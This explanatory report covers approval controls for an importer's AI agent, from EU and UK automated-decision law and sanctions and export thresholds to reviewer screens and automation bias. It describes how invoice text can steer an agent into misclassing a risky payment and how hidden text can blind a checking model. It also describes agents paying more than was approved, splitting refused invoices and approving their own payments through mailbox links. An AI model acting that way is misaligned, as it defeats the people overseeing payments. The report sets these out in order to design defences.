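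Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires prior approval for remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to identify a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. They can come from different organizations, and one may be the system's operator, according to Mishcon de Reya. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)* shows that the category excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. The two-person check therefore doesn't apply when a finance director uses facial recognition to confirm her identity before approving a payment.

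These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to its recitals, the start was delayed because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so the exemption may not last long for an agent whose vendor keeps replacing the model.

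Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The recitals give as examples the automatic refusal of online credit applications and online recruiting without human intervention. A company may fully automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Otherwise, a human must take part before the decision takes effect, which amounts to prior approval. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision and obtain human intervention, which amounts to review on request.

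Adding a person who always follows the machine may not satisfy Article 22. In its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), the Court of Justice considered a loan refusal that followed a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant could be left without protection, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender could not explain the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects.

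Han distinguishes between a credit agent that summarizes an applicant's file, leaving the decision to a human, and one that denies the loan. The *SCHUFA* judgment complicates this distinction because the difference now depends on what the human does with the agent's work. If the importer's agent recommends refusing credit to a sole trader, and the clerk has followed all 300 of its previous recommendations, the recommendation itself may count as the decision.

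The UK, by contrast, has let companies automate most significant decisions about people since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Review on request corrects only the errors that somebody complains about. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a decision that gets only token approval still counts as solely automated.

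In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower change to Article 22 that would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, written after the AI Act amendments came out in July 2026, reports that the GDPR proposals were still under negotiation.

| Rule | What it covers | What it demands | Status in October 2026 |
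|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems | People able to override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, two-person check | Remote biometric identification | Prior approval by at least two people | Applies from December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects on a person | A human in the decision beforehand; under the contract and consent exceptions, review on request | In force |
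| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same kind of decision | Review on request, with stricter limits for sensitive data | In force |

US federal credit law, by contrast, lets a lender refuse credit without a person making the decision, but the lender generally has to give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's framework has no legal force, but it is written for agents and names actions that a person should approve first. IMDA launched it in January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and revised it in May. It suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

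- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, taking final decisions in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may trigger liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything the user chooses to add, such as purchases above a certain amount

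Unusual behavior is a useful addition to the four tests, because an action that is harmless in itself can be alarming in context. For example, an agent that pays bearings invoices has no reason to open the personnel files. The irreversible category is too broad for the importer if the director takes it literally, because it would cover payments and messages, which are most of what the importer's agent does.

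### The importer's table

The director applies the tests to eleven actions. "Forbidden" means forbidden to the agent, so her staff can still do these things themselves.

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to its order | Automatic | Changes nothing outside the company |
| Send a payment reminder in fixed wording | Automatic | A person has already approved the wording |
| Correct a delivery date in the importer's own records | Later review | Staff can restore the old date |
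| Pay a matched invoice of up to $10,000 | Later review of a random sample | The monetary and cumulative limits cap the loss |
| File a customs entry with a code an expert has approved for that part | Later review | The importer can correct and disclose an error |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Prior approval | The next payment may be impossible to recover |
| Accept a supplier's new terms, or drop a claim | Prior approval | Gives up the importer's rights |
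| Refuse credit to a sole trader | Prior approval | Significantly affects a person, and the GDPR may require it |
| Submit the tax return | Prior approval | An officer must examine it and sign |
| Rank or reject job applicants | Forbidden | Could make the importer the provider of a high-risk system |
| Send lawyers' letters outside the company | Forbidden | Could forfeit privilege |

The rule in the credit row holds refusals for human review but lets grants through. A monetary limit would do the opposite, holding large grants of credit and letting every refusal through, because a refusal costs the importer nothing. The importer needs the monetary limit to protect its money and the credit rule to protect the applicant.

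The importer's agent is forbidden to rank job applicants mainly because it was built to handle invoices. The importer could buy a product designed for ranking applicants, but it has no good reason to improvise one from its invoice agent. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, uses agents to match and score candidates but keeps people in charge of both shortlisting and the final choice. Human control of shortlisting matters because an applicant rejected at that stage never reaches the final choice.

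### Two ways that classing fails

The table protects the importer only if the agent doesn't decide which row applies to its own action. Suppose a manufacturer sends a document headed "Order acknowledgement" and asks for confirmation. The second page adds new terms that cap the manufacturer's liability for faulty parts. If the agent classes its reply as a routine message and sends it, the importer may have accepted those terms, even though nobody deceived the agent.

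A criminal can cause the same failure deliberately by writing in an invoice that the new bank account is a routine correction and that the buyer's staff have already checked it. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, therefore advises against relying on a language model to classify a request if the model has read the untrusted content. The guidance comes from a vendor and reports no tests, but the reasoning is sound, because letting the agent classify the request lets whoever wrote the invoice influence whether a person checks it.

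Broad classes cause the opposite failure, holding too many actions for approval. If the agent sends 3,000 emails a month and the director reviews all of them, as IMDA's wording might suggest, the reviews would take 100 hours at two minutes each. AWS warns against sending every action to a person, but in its baseline it asks for a reviewer even for low-risk changes to data, which would include every ledger entry the agent makes. The same baseline lets agents read freely, which is too lenient for the lawyers' letters.

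Splitting the agent's powers into narrower ones helps with both failures. The director can give the agent three functions instead of a general ability to send email: one sends the payment reminder, one asks about a delivery and has fields only for the order number and the date, and one sends messages in the agent's own words. The software holds only messages sent with the third function for review. If nine emails in ten fit the first two, the review takes ten hours instead of 100. The agent also can't accept new terms by mistake through a function that can only ask about a delivery. IMDA similarly recommends tools that require strict input formats. The drawback is that some of the correspondence will sound stiff.

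### Who should do the classing

People should define the classes in advance, and software with fixed rules should apply them. At the importer, the accounts manager and a lawyer should fill in the table of classes together, because the manager knows what each function does and the lawyer knows what it can commit the company to. Before the agent's request takes effect, the software looks up the function in the table and runs, holds or refuses it, without using the agent's own description of the request.

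An action's fixed class can set the minimum level of review, which circumstances can raise. AWS suggests combining the class with signals such as the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies. For example, a person would normally review a change to a delivery date after it is made, but the software could hold the change for approval if it were the fortieth in an hour.

Fixed rules cannot detect whether a sentence waives a claim. IMDA accepts that safeguards built on a model can work better where a risk is hard to define by rule. The importer could have a second model read outgoing messages and flag possible promises, as long as a flag can only move a message to a stricter class. A false alarm then takes a reviewer two minutes, and if hidden text in a supplier's email makes the second model miss a promise, the message stays in the class that the fixed rules gave it.

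Reviewers will want to stop approving the same thing repeatedly. AWS allows a person to approve a pattern once, but only if the approval covers a specific operation and the company can revoke it. Higher-risk actions should be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation. AWS rejects blanket approvals for a whole type of action because they remove human oversight from it. The director could approve one manufacturer's standard delivery terms this way. Software would then compare the text and hold the next acceptance if any word had changed. Similarly, Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's case studies, can ask for fresh approval when something suspicious has been added to a command that a developer already cleared.

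No table will list everything an agent might try. IMDA advises companies to refuse by default any new action that has no approval policy. In the first few weeks this will block a lot of harmless work, and staff will press for a general exception. Instead of granting one, the accounts manager should add a row to the table for each blocked action the agent needs.

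## Set limits for actions that cross a border

The classes in the importer's table don't depend on where the supplier is, so the agent would treat a matched $600 invoice from Istanbul the same as one from Ohio. A cross-border limit separates foreign actions from domestic ones, but the finance director first has to decide which actions count as foreign, and the answer isn't always obvious.

### What makes an action cross-border

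Whether an action crosses a border depends on a different location under each law. It depends on where the buyer and seller have their places of business under sales law, where the banks are under payment rules, where the goods come from under customs law, and where the data goes under privacy law. A filing is foreign if it goes to a foreign authority. One purchase can therefore be domestic under one law and foreign under another. Suppose the importer, a US company, buys bearings that a German manufacturer keeps in a New Jersey warehouse, and pays into the manufacturer's New York account. German law may govern the contract even though neither the goods nor the money leaves the United States.

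The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering. Under FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation*, a payment is cross-border if any bank in the chain is in a different country from the others. The location of the messaging system makes no difference. The European Economic Area counts as a single country, so a transfer from Munich to Paris is domestic under this definition, while one from Chicago to Paris is cross-border.

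An account number may not show which country the money will go to. Some banks issue virtual account numbers, which redirect money to another account, so a number that begins with Germany's country code may lead to a bank elsewhere. FATF notes that the paying bank usually can't tell a virtual number from an ordinary one. An agent that reads the country from the first two letters has the same problem, so the importer should ask each supplier which bank holds its account and in which country.

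The location of the agent's server rarely matters for orders and payments. UETA, the state law on electronic contracts, normally treats an electronic record as sent from the sender's place of business, wherever the computer is. Location can matter for data, though, because uploading a controlled technical drawing to a foreign server can count as an export under US law. The rules excuse many transfers that stay encrypted from end to end, but an AI model needs the drawing decrypted to work on it. Showing the drawing to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

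The importer's software should record a separate country for the other party, its bank, the goods, the data and the receiving authority, because a single "foreign" flag on each action would hide these differences.

### Find the governing law

Courts in most countries let two businesses choose the law that governs their sale. If they don't choose one in the contract, courts in the European Union normally apply the law of the seller's country, under the Rome I Regulation. US courts generally apply the law of the state most closely connected to the deal. A United Nations convention on international sales also applies between a US buyer and a German seller unless they exclude it. Simply choosing German law doesn't exclude the convention, because it is part of German law.

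Suppose the agent exceeds its $10,000 order limit and buys $45,000 of bearings from the German manufacturer, on terms that choose German law. That choice may not settle whether the importer is bound. Rome I expressly excludes the question of whether an agent can bind a principal to a third party, and the UN convention doesn't cover it either. The choice-of-law clause can't prove the agent's authority, because it binds the importer only if someone with authority agreed to it.

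Countries fill this gap differently. US courts often treat a principal as bound if it would be bound under the law of the place where the agent dealt with the other side. France, the Netherlands and a few other countries follow a 1978 Hague convention, which starts from the law of the agent's place of business. Software has no place of business, and it is hard to say where it deals with anyone. A court might use the importer's address instead.

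A court might also treat the software as a tool, in which case no question of an agent's authority arises. Under Rome I, German law would then determine whether the importer agreed to the contract, because German law would govern the contract if it were valid. Whether the importer is bound could therefore depend on whether the court treats the software as an agent or a tool.

The easiest remedy is for a person at the importer to sign a framework agreement with each regular foreign supplier before the purchasing system orders anything. The agreement should state the $10,000 limit and name the law that governs both the sales and the authority of the purchasing system. Since a person signed it, nobody can object that software chose the law. German law lets a principal choose in advance the law that governs an agent's authority, if the agent and the other party know of the choice, a condition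 clearly written for human agents.

No such clause has any effect on sanctions, export controls or customs law, which apply whatever the parties agree.

### Four ways to use an amount

| Kind of rule | What the amount decides | Main figures |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Nothing, in general | None |
| Payment information | What the banks must record, send and verify | 1,000 dollars or euros (FATF), €1,000 (EU), $3,000 (US) |
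| Export control | Whether an unlicensed shipment needs a filing | $2,500 for each class of goods (US) |
| Customs | How simple the import entry can be | $2,500 (US) |

**Sanctions.** The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and companies that US companies may not deal with and whose property they must freeze. Some programs have exceptions, but no general rule exempts small payments. Civil liability is strict, so a company can owe a penalty even if it didn't know whom it was paying.

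The list also doesn't name every sanctioned entity. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* explains that the sanctions extend to any entity in which listed persons own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. Two listed owners with 30% and 20% are enough. If a listed person owns 60% of a holding company that owns 55% of a supplier, OFAC treats the supplier as blocked, because each stake is at least 50%. Software that multiplies the two stakes gets 33% and wrongly lets the payment through.

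Payment information rules bind banks. The amount of a payment affects what information banks must send and check, but not whether the payment is legal. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) revised its standard, Recommendation 16, in June 2025 and expects countries to apply it by the end of 2030 (FATF, 2025). Above a threshold of at most 1,000 dollars or euros, a cross-border payment must carry the payer's address and, for a company, an official identifier if one exists. The paying bank must also verify the payer's details. Below the threshold, names and account numbers are generally enough.

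In the United States, the duty to send information with a transfer starts at $3,000, according to Mayer Brown's *FATF Revises AML Standards For Certain Funds Transfers* (2025). eCFR's *Records to be made and retained by banks* sets the same threshold for keeping records. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1113* (2023) has applied since 30 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1113* (2023). According to a European Parliament summary, it is meant to require banks to verify details only when a payment exceeds €1,000 or seems linked to others that together exceed that sum.

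A payment below these thresholds can still violate sanctions. Mayer Brown notes that the revised standard doesn't itself require banks to screen for sanctions in real time, and leaves that to national rules and industry practice. Under the standard's new protection for payers, banks that receive cross-border payments above the threshold will have to take steps to detect money going to the wrong recipient, for example by comparing the name with the account number. A $900 payment on a forged invoice could go through without that check.

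**Export control.** Even an importer exports sometimes, for instance when it returns a faulty part to the manufacturer. Under US rules, an exporter must generally file details of a shipment with the government if the goods in any one class are worth more than $2,500. If the goods need an export license, it must file at any value. Suppose the importer sends three shipments to a customer in Mexico:

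| Shipment | Filing needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 of bearings and $2,000 of seals, neither needing a license | No | Neither class exceeds $2,500 |
| $2,600 of bearings that need no license | Yes | One class exceeds $2,500 |
| One $300 part that needs a license | Yes | The license requirement overrides the value test |

An agent that compared the invoice total with $2,500 would waste a few minutes filing for the $4,000 shipment and break the law by not filing for the $300 part. Somebody has to classify the goods before the agent can apply the value test correctly.

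The tariff code on the import entry doesn't determine a part's export class. The United States controls exports of certain high-precision bearings made of monel or beryllium, for example, but ordinary ball bearings can have the same tariff code. An expert should therefore approve each part's export class as well as its tariff code.

Export restrictions can also depend on who the buyer is. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that automatically extends its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list (BIS, 2025). BIS suspended the rule that November and has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

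National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* says the export rule copies OFAC's ownership test but covers only foreign companies. It warns that searching the government's combined list of names will no longer be enough. An exporter that knows of a listed owner but can't establish the size of the stake may need a license, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). Liability is strict here too. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) notes that ignorance may reduce a penalty but is not a complete defense.

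Goods worth up to $2,500 can usually enter the United States through a simpler "informal" customs entry, though customs officers may demand a formal one for any goods. Until 2025, a shipment worth $800 or less could enter without duty and with very little paperwork. Congress created this exemption in 1938, with a limit of $1, because collecting tiny duties cost more than it brought in. The break-even formula rests on the same reasoning, which failed here because the number of shipments grew too large. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption* (2026) counts 139 million exempt shipments in 2015 and more than 1.36 billion in the 2024 fiscal year.

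The exemption has since changed repeatedly. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The $800 Free Pass Is Gone* (2026) gives the dates:

- February 2025: the president begins to suspend the exemption for China and Hong Kong, then briefly restores it.
- 2 May 2025: it ends for China and Hong Kong.
- 29 August 2025: the suspension extends to every country.
- 20 February 2026: the Supreme Court strikes down tariffs that the president had imposed under the same emergency law, and he continues the suspension by a new order.
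- 13 August 2026: the US Court of International Trade upholds his power to end the exemption.
- 1 July 2027: the exemption ends by statute.

In June 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection wrote the suspension into its regulations, with a parallel rule for mail. The August case came from a family-run auto parts distributor that had built its business on duty-free parcels from Mexico. An importer could make a smaller version of the same mistake by writing "no entry needed up to $800" into its agent's rules in 2024 and never updating it. Every legal limit in the software needs a source, an expiry date and an employee who checks it.

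### The order of checks

The importer's software should check the party, the goods, the destination and the amount, in that order. The party comes first because a deal with a sanctioned party can't go ahead, whatever the goods are worth. The software has to check the supplier's owners and bank as well as its name, and it has to do this for domestic payments too, since a sanctioned person can own a company in Ohio.

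The software checks the goods before the amount because the $2,500 export test applies to each class of goods separately. It checks the goods before the destination mostly for convenience. A license decision depends on both, since the same part may ship to Germany without a license but need one for China. If the destination is under a broad embargo, as Cuba is, the software can stop the shipment before checking the goods.

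When the software reaches the amount, it uses it only to determine the form of the paperwork and to apply the importer's own monetary limit. Computers can run all four checks in well under a second, so the order hardly affects speed. The order determines which result prevails, and a small amount must never release an action that an earlier check has stopped.

### A $600 payment to a sanctioned owner's company

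Suppose a workshop in Istanbul sends the importer a $600 invoice for seals. The workshop is not on any sanctions list, but a businessman on OFAC's list owns 60% of it. The invoice matches an order and is far below the $10,000 payment limit and below the thresholds for extra payment information. If the software checks only names and amounts, the agent will pay the invoice and the importer will violate US sanctions.

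Sending the payment to a reviewer would probably not have helped, because an invoice doesn't show who owns the supplier. Even a reviewer who knew the owner could not have approved the payment, since only a license from OFAC could make it lawful. The payment belongs under "forbidden" in the importer's table, and a person should decide whether the ownership record is right. If the workshop has already delivered the seals, the unpaid $600 may be frozen property, which the importer must report to OFAC within ten business days.

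The maximum civil penalty under most programs was $377,700 in 2025, or twice the transaction if that was more. The usual penalty for a payment this small would be much lower. Under OFAC's enforcement guidelines, the starting figure in a case that isn't egregious is $1,000 if the importer didn't disclose the payment and $300 if it did. OFAC can also close a minor case with a warning letter. But each payment is a separate violation, so if an agent paid the workshop every week for a year and the importer didn't disclose the payments, the starting figure would be $52,000.

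The importer can prevent this by asking for ownership details when it takes on a supplier, checking them against an outside database and repeating the check on a schedule. Software can compare the stored owners with the latest list before each payment, so the work of collecting and checking ownership details grows with the number of suppliers rather than invoices.

### A €9,500 invoice and a $10,000 limit

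The German manufacturer sends an invoice for €9,500. At an assumed rate of $1.04 to the euro, it is worth $9,880 on Monday, under the importer's limit. By Friday, when the agent is due to pay, the euro has risen to $1.06 and the invoice is worth $10,070.

The difference is trivial for preventing loss. A review of this payment would cost $8 and, under the break-even formula, save about $7.90 at Monday's rate or $8.06 at Friday's. But the agent should not be able to choose the rate or the payment day, because it could then choose whether a person sees the payment. The simplest solution is to give euro invoices a separate limit of €9,000, which the director adjusts each January. The invoice then goes to a reviewer on Monday, however the exchange rate changes by Friday.

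US banks must also keep a record of instructions to send more than $10,000 abroad, under a rule that CustomsMobile reproduces. Friday's payment would need such a record and Monday's would not, but the bank has to keep it, not the importer. RUSI's *Getting the Financial Action Task Force’s Travel Rule Right* (2026) observes that where a currency is volatile, the same transaction can also be above FATF's threshold one day and below it a few days later.

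When a legal limit does bind the importer, the importer has to use that limit's conversion rule. US customs generally converts an invoice at an official quarterly rate for the date the goods left the exporting country, unless the daily rate differs by 5% or more. If the quarterly rate is $1.03 per euro, a €2,400 shipment has a customs value of $2,472 and qualifies for informal entry, even if the importer pays $2,544 for it on Friday. Both dollar figures are correct, so software that compares customs entries with payments should compare them in euros. Otherwise it will report errors that don't exist.

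### Three policies for conflicting rules

An action that involves two countries often falls under both countries' rules. The importer could apply the strictest rule everywhere, apply each country's rules only where they hold, or send every foreign action to a person. In this example, the importer has 150 foreign suppliers in five countries. Of its 1,000 monthly payments, 300 go abroad, and 40 of those already need review because of their size.

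Applying the strictest rule everywhere is the simplest option to program, and it is cheap for rules about collecting information. If it takes 15 minutes to get each foreign supplier's owners, bank and official identifier, covering all the suppliers costs $1,800 in staff time. FATF expects banks to do this where countries' thresholds differ, because incomplete information leads to delays and rejected payments. But it also warns that going beyond the standard can raise costs and shut people out of the financial system.

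The larger drawback of this policy is that the importer turns away lawful business. UK sanctions, for example, can cover a company that a listed person controls without owning half of it, while OFAC's 50% rule depends only on ownership. If the importer applied the UK test everywhere, it would drop some suppliers it could legally pay from the United States.

Sometimes two countries' laws conflict and neither is stricter, so software can't resolve the conflict by choosing the more cautious setting. For example, US sanctions on Cuba bind the foreign subsidiaries of US companies, but a 1996 EU regulation forbids companies in the EU from complying with several of those sanctions. If the importer had a German subsidiary and a Cuban customer asked it for spare parts, selling them could break US law, and refusing because of US law could break EU law.

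Applying each country's rules locally avoids needless refusals, but someone has to keep the rules up to date. If a lawyer's annual review costs $3,000 per country, the importer pays $15,000 a year for five countries. Annual reviews may also be too infrequent. The $800 exemption and the BIS ownership rule each changed several times in under two years, so the agent could apply an old rule for months before the next review.

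Sending every foreign action to a person for review would add 260 reviews a month for payments alone, at a cost of $2,080. By the break-even formula, those reviews would prevent about $270 in payment errors, and the reviewer still wouldn't see who owns the workshop in Istanbul. The policy makes sense for a company with a few foreign payments a month, or for the first few weeks in a new country.

A mixture works better for the importer. The importer should apply the strictest standard to the information it collects about suppliers, since that costs little and turns no supplier away. For sanctions, customs and export rules, it should follow the law of each country involved, because applying another country's rule blocks lawful trade or produces the wrong form. A person should review new foreign suppliers, changes of ownership, possible matches with a sanctions list, the first export of a part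 to a country, and any action that one country requires and another forbids. Twenty such cases a month, at half an hour each, would cost $480. Conflicts between national laws should go straight to a lawyer.

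## Build the approval step so that the reviewer can decide

The importer's limits now send about 380 actions a month to a person: 60 large payments, 300 emails in the agent's own words and 20 foreign cases. Reviewing them takes 30 hours at the review times assumed so far. Almost all of these requests will be in order. The reviewers are there to catch the few that aren't, which a badly built approval step makes very hard.

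### From proposal to record

Suppose the agent is trying to pay a $38,400 invoice from a bearings supplier in Ohio. It can't reach the bank itself, so it sends the importer's payment software a request containing the payee, account number, amount and invoice.

A separate program then compares the request with the limits. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, describe such a program as a function:

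$$\text{Eval}(q, \Pi) = (d, \Gamma).$$

Here *q* is the request, Π is the company's set of rules, *d* is the decision, and Γ is a list of obligations that come with it, such as human approval or a log entry. For the Ohio invoice, the program would permit the payment only if a person approves it. The program is deterministic, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. All five authors work for a software vendor, but the idea of keeping authorization rules outside the application is much older than AI agents.

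The software now holds the payment. Stripe returns an approval-required error to the agent and automatically opens a request for a reviewer. The agent can work on other invoices in the meantime. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a hold that can last for months without keeping the agent running. For agents that write their own code, Cloudflare's software records the exact function and its inputs, then stops before running the function. After approval, it reruns the same code but takes the results of completed steps from a log. Without that log, a restart could pay an earlier invoice twice.

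An approval must apply only to the exact payment the reviewer saw. In the simulated banks described earlier, agents sometimes paid more than the approved amount. The safest design is for the software to store the request and execute it after approval, rather than having the agent resend it. The software can also compute a hash of the request, a short code that changes if even one digit is altered, and block the payment if the code no longer matches. The approval should lapse if the supplier's bank details change before the money leaves.

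The software records the request as the reviewer saw it, the rule that stopped it, the reviewer's name and decision, and when the reviewer opened the request and decided on it. It also records what the bank did, because an approved payment can still fail. Stripe logs approval and completion as separate events for this reason.

Teams should check sample code carefully before copying it. The approve button in one of Cloudflare's samples submits the name "admin" no matter who presses it, so a team that used it unchanged would log every approval under "admin". In another sample, the log is labeled immutable but is an ordinary table in the agent's own database, and nothing in the code prevents later edits. The importer should keep its log in a different system, where the agent can't change past entries.

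### What the reviewer must see

Cloudflare advises developers to show users exactly what an action will do, including all of its inputs. But its sample approval list shows only an amount, a description and the requester's name. On that screen, the Ohio payment would appear as "Pay supplier invoice, $38,400", and the reviewer would have no grounds for refusing it.

A useful screen has five items:

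| What the reviewer needs | What the screen shows for the Ohio invoice | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The supplier's registered name, its bank and its account number | Supplier register |
| Amount | $38,400, compared with $34,800 on the order | Invoice and order |
| Purpose | 1,200 bearings, which the warehouse has received | Order and warehouse records |
| What is unusual | The account changed six days ago, and the invoice charges $32 a bearing instead of $29 | Comparison with the order and past payments |
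| What cannot be undone | The bank may be unable to recover the transfer | The importer's table of classes |

The approval screen should show the unusual items first, because they are the reason for the reviewer to spend ten minutes on this payment rather than another.

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. If the agent fills in the screen, any mistake it makes in reading the invoice will also appear in what the reviewer sees. For example, an agent that took a forged invoice for a real one would present the criminal's account as the supplier's. The software should therefore take the facts from the importer's own records.

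Stripe lets an agent attach a justification to its request, and a company can tell requesters what the justification should contain. A justification helps when the purpose isn't obvious from the order. But the agent may have taken its reasons from the invoice, so the screen should label the justification as the agent's account and put it below the facts.

A reviewer who has doubts also needs a way to resolve them. The screen should show the supplier's telephone number from the register, because calling the number on a forged invoice would reach the forger. Refusing should take no more effort than approving. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation, a busy employee will find reasons to approve.

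The reviewer needs different facts for an email than for a filing. To judge whether a reply gives up a claim, she has to read the supplier's message as well as the agent's answer. For a customs entry, she needs the description of the part, the proposed code, and the code the company used last time.

### When nobody answers

The software must treat silence as refusal. If it pays whenever nobody objects within a day, the importer has replaced prior approval with later review, and a criminal can get a fake invoice paid by sending it just before a holiday, when nobody is likely to be checking.

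Cloudflare's sample sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. If nobody approves within seven days, the task stops. Stripe's requests expire after 14 days, which is too slow for an invoice with a ten-day discount. Stripe emails reviewers only if a rule names them individually. If the rule names a role instead, such as all administrators, nobody gets an email, and a request could expire because each administrator assumed another had seen it.

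The importer should name one reviewer and one deputy for each kind of request. The software could remind the reviewer after four hours, pass the request to the deputy after a day, and let it expire after three working days. That schedule would be dangerous for a tax return, because missing the filing deadline is itself harmful. The software should warn the finance director well before the deadline and keep the return on hold.

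After a refusal, an agent may pursue its goal another way, for instance by splitting the invoice or describing it differently. The software should block new requests for the same invoice until a person reopens it.

### Keep the limits out of the agent's reach

*Think Before You Act* proposes instead that the agent apply the rules itself. Before each consequential action, the agent would consult a written set of rules, and then proceed, correct itself or turn to a person. The paper cites research in organizational psychology which finds that people follow rules they have internalized more reliably than rules imposed by others. It reports that having the agent consult the rules produced more consistent compliance in its case studies than outside enforcement.

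The limitations listed in the paper are a strong argument against relying on this approach when money is involved. A model can answer the same question about the rules differently on different occasions, and hostile text can manipulate it. The paper also says that a model doesn't internalize rules as people do, because it reads them afresh each time, which makes the comparison with employees much weaker.

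The importer should still tell the agent its rules. An agent that knows it may not waive a claim will draft fewer emails that waive one, and no simple program can check an email for that. But the importer should enforce the rules outside the agent. Comparing $38,400 with $10,000 takes no judgment, so there is nothing to gain from letting a model do it.

The agent must also be unable to change the rules. Besides raising the limit, it could edit the supplier register so that a new account looks old, or add a reviewer who approves everything. If approval links arrive by email and the agent reads the finance department's mailbox, it can approve its own payment by opening the link. Approval should therefore require something the agent can't use, such as a fingerprint on the reviewer's phone.

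Fireblocks builds this separation into its vaults. The agent never holds the private keys (the secret codes that authorize payments) and has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment. Reviewers approve large payments in a mobile app. Fireblocks also recommends requiring two approvals for any change to the payment rules, so that nobody can quietly widen an agent's authority. Stripe can also require approval for changes to its approval rules, but its default rules for agents don't include this, so customers have to add it. By default, only administrators can edit the rules, which is a good reason never to give an agent an administrator's login.

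### What an approval proves

A Stripe or Fireblocks approval is useful inside the company that gave it, but a seller who receives an order can't look it up. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, says today's payment systems are designed for a human who is present at checkout and provide little verifiable evidence of what the user intended.

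Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to supply that evidence with signed mandates, which are digital documents that reveal any tampering. The specification defines a Checkout Mandate for what the user is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for the payment. Each has a receipt, and the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. The names may change because AP2's developers are still standardizing it in FIDO working groups.

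A mandate proves different things depending on whether the user is present for the purchase. An introduction to AP2 distinguishes a Cart Mandate, in which the user approves the exact items, from an Intent Mandate, which sets conditions under which the agent can buy later. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, uses different names and explains how the later purchase works. The user authorizes an "open" mandate that contains the limits and names the agent's cryptographic key. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate for one purchase. The closed mandate represents the user's authorization only if the keys match and the purchase satisfies the limits. Verifiers also check that the mandates refer to the same merchant-signed checkout, so nobody can attach the approval to a different basket.

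*Beyond the Mandate* adds that a system can enforce the limits even if they don't faithfully represent what the user meant. Suppose the finance director authorizes the agent to buy bearings for up to $10,000, and it orders $9,600 worth in the wrong size. The seller can prove that every signature is valid. This leaves the importer worse off than it would be with no mandate, because it can hardly deny authorizing the purchase.

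| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe approval | A designated reviewer, other than the requester, approved this request | Whether the reviewer understood it |
| Fireblocks payment below the approval threshold | The payment met the company's rules | Whether anyone wanted this purchase |
| Fireblocks payment above the threshold | An approver also confirmed it | Whether the approver understood it |
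| AP2 mandate for exact items | The user authorized this purchase, provided that the verifier checks the user's credential or trusts the agent's provider | Whether the user read the list |
| AP2 mandate with advance limits | The purchase fell within limits the user had authorized | Whether the limits match what the user wanted |

According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, if a firm's customers use agents, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wants the firm to work out what consents are in place and what each agent is allowed to do. The firm should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all. A mandate could show what consents are in place, but neither a mandate nor an approval log can show that anyone thought about the purchase before approving it.

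### Whether reviewers catch errors

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* They gave students a simulated flying task, and half of them had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid wrongly told students to act, they obeyed about 65% of the time, even though their other instruments contradicted it.

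Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

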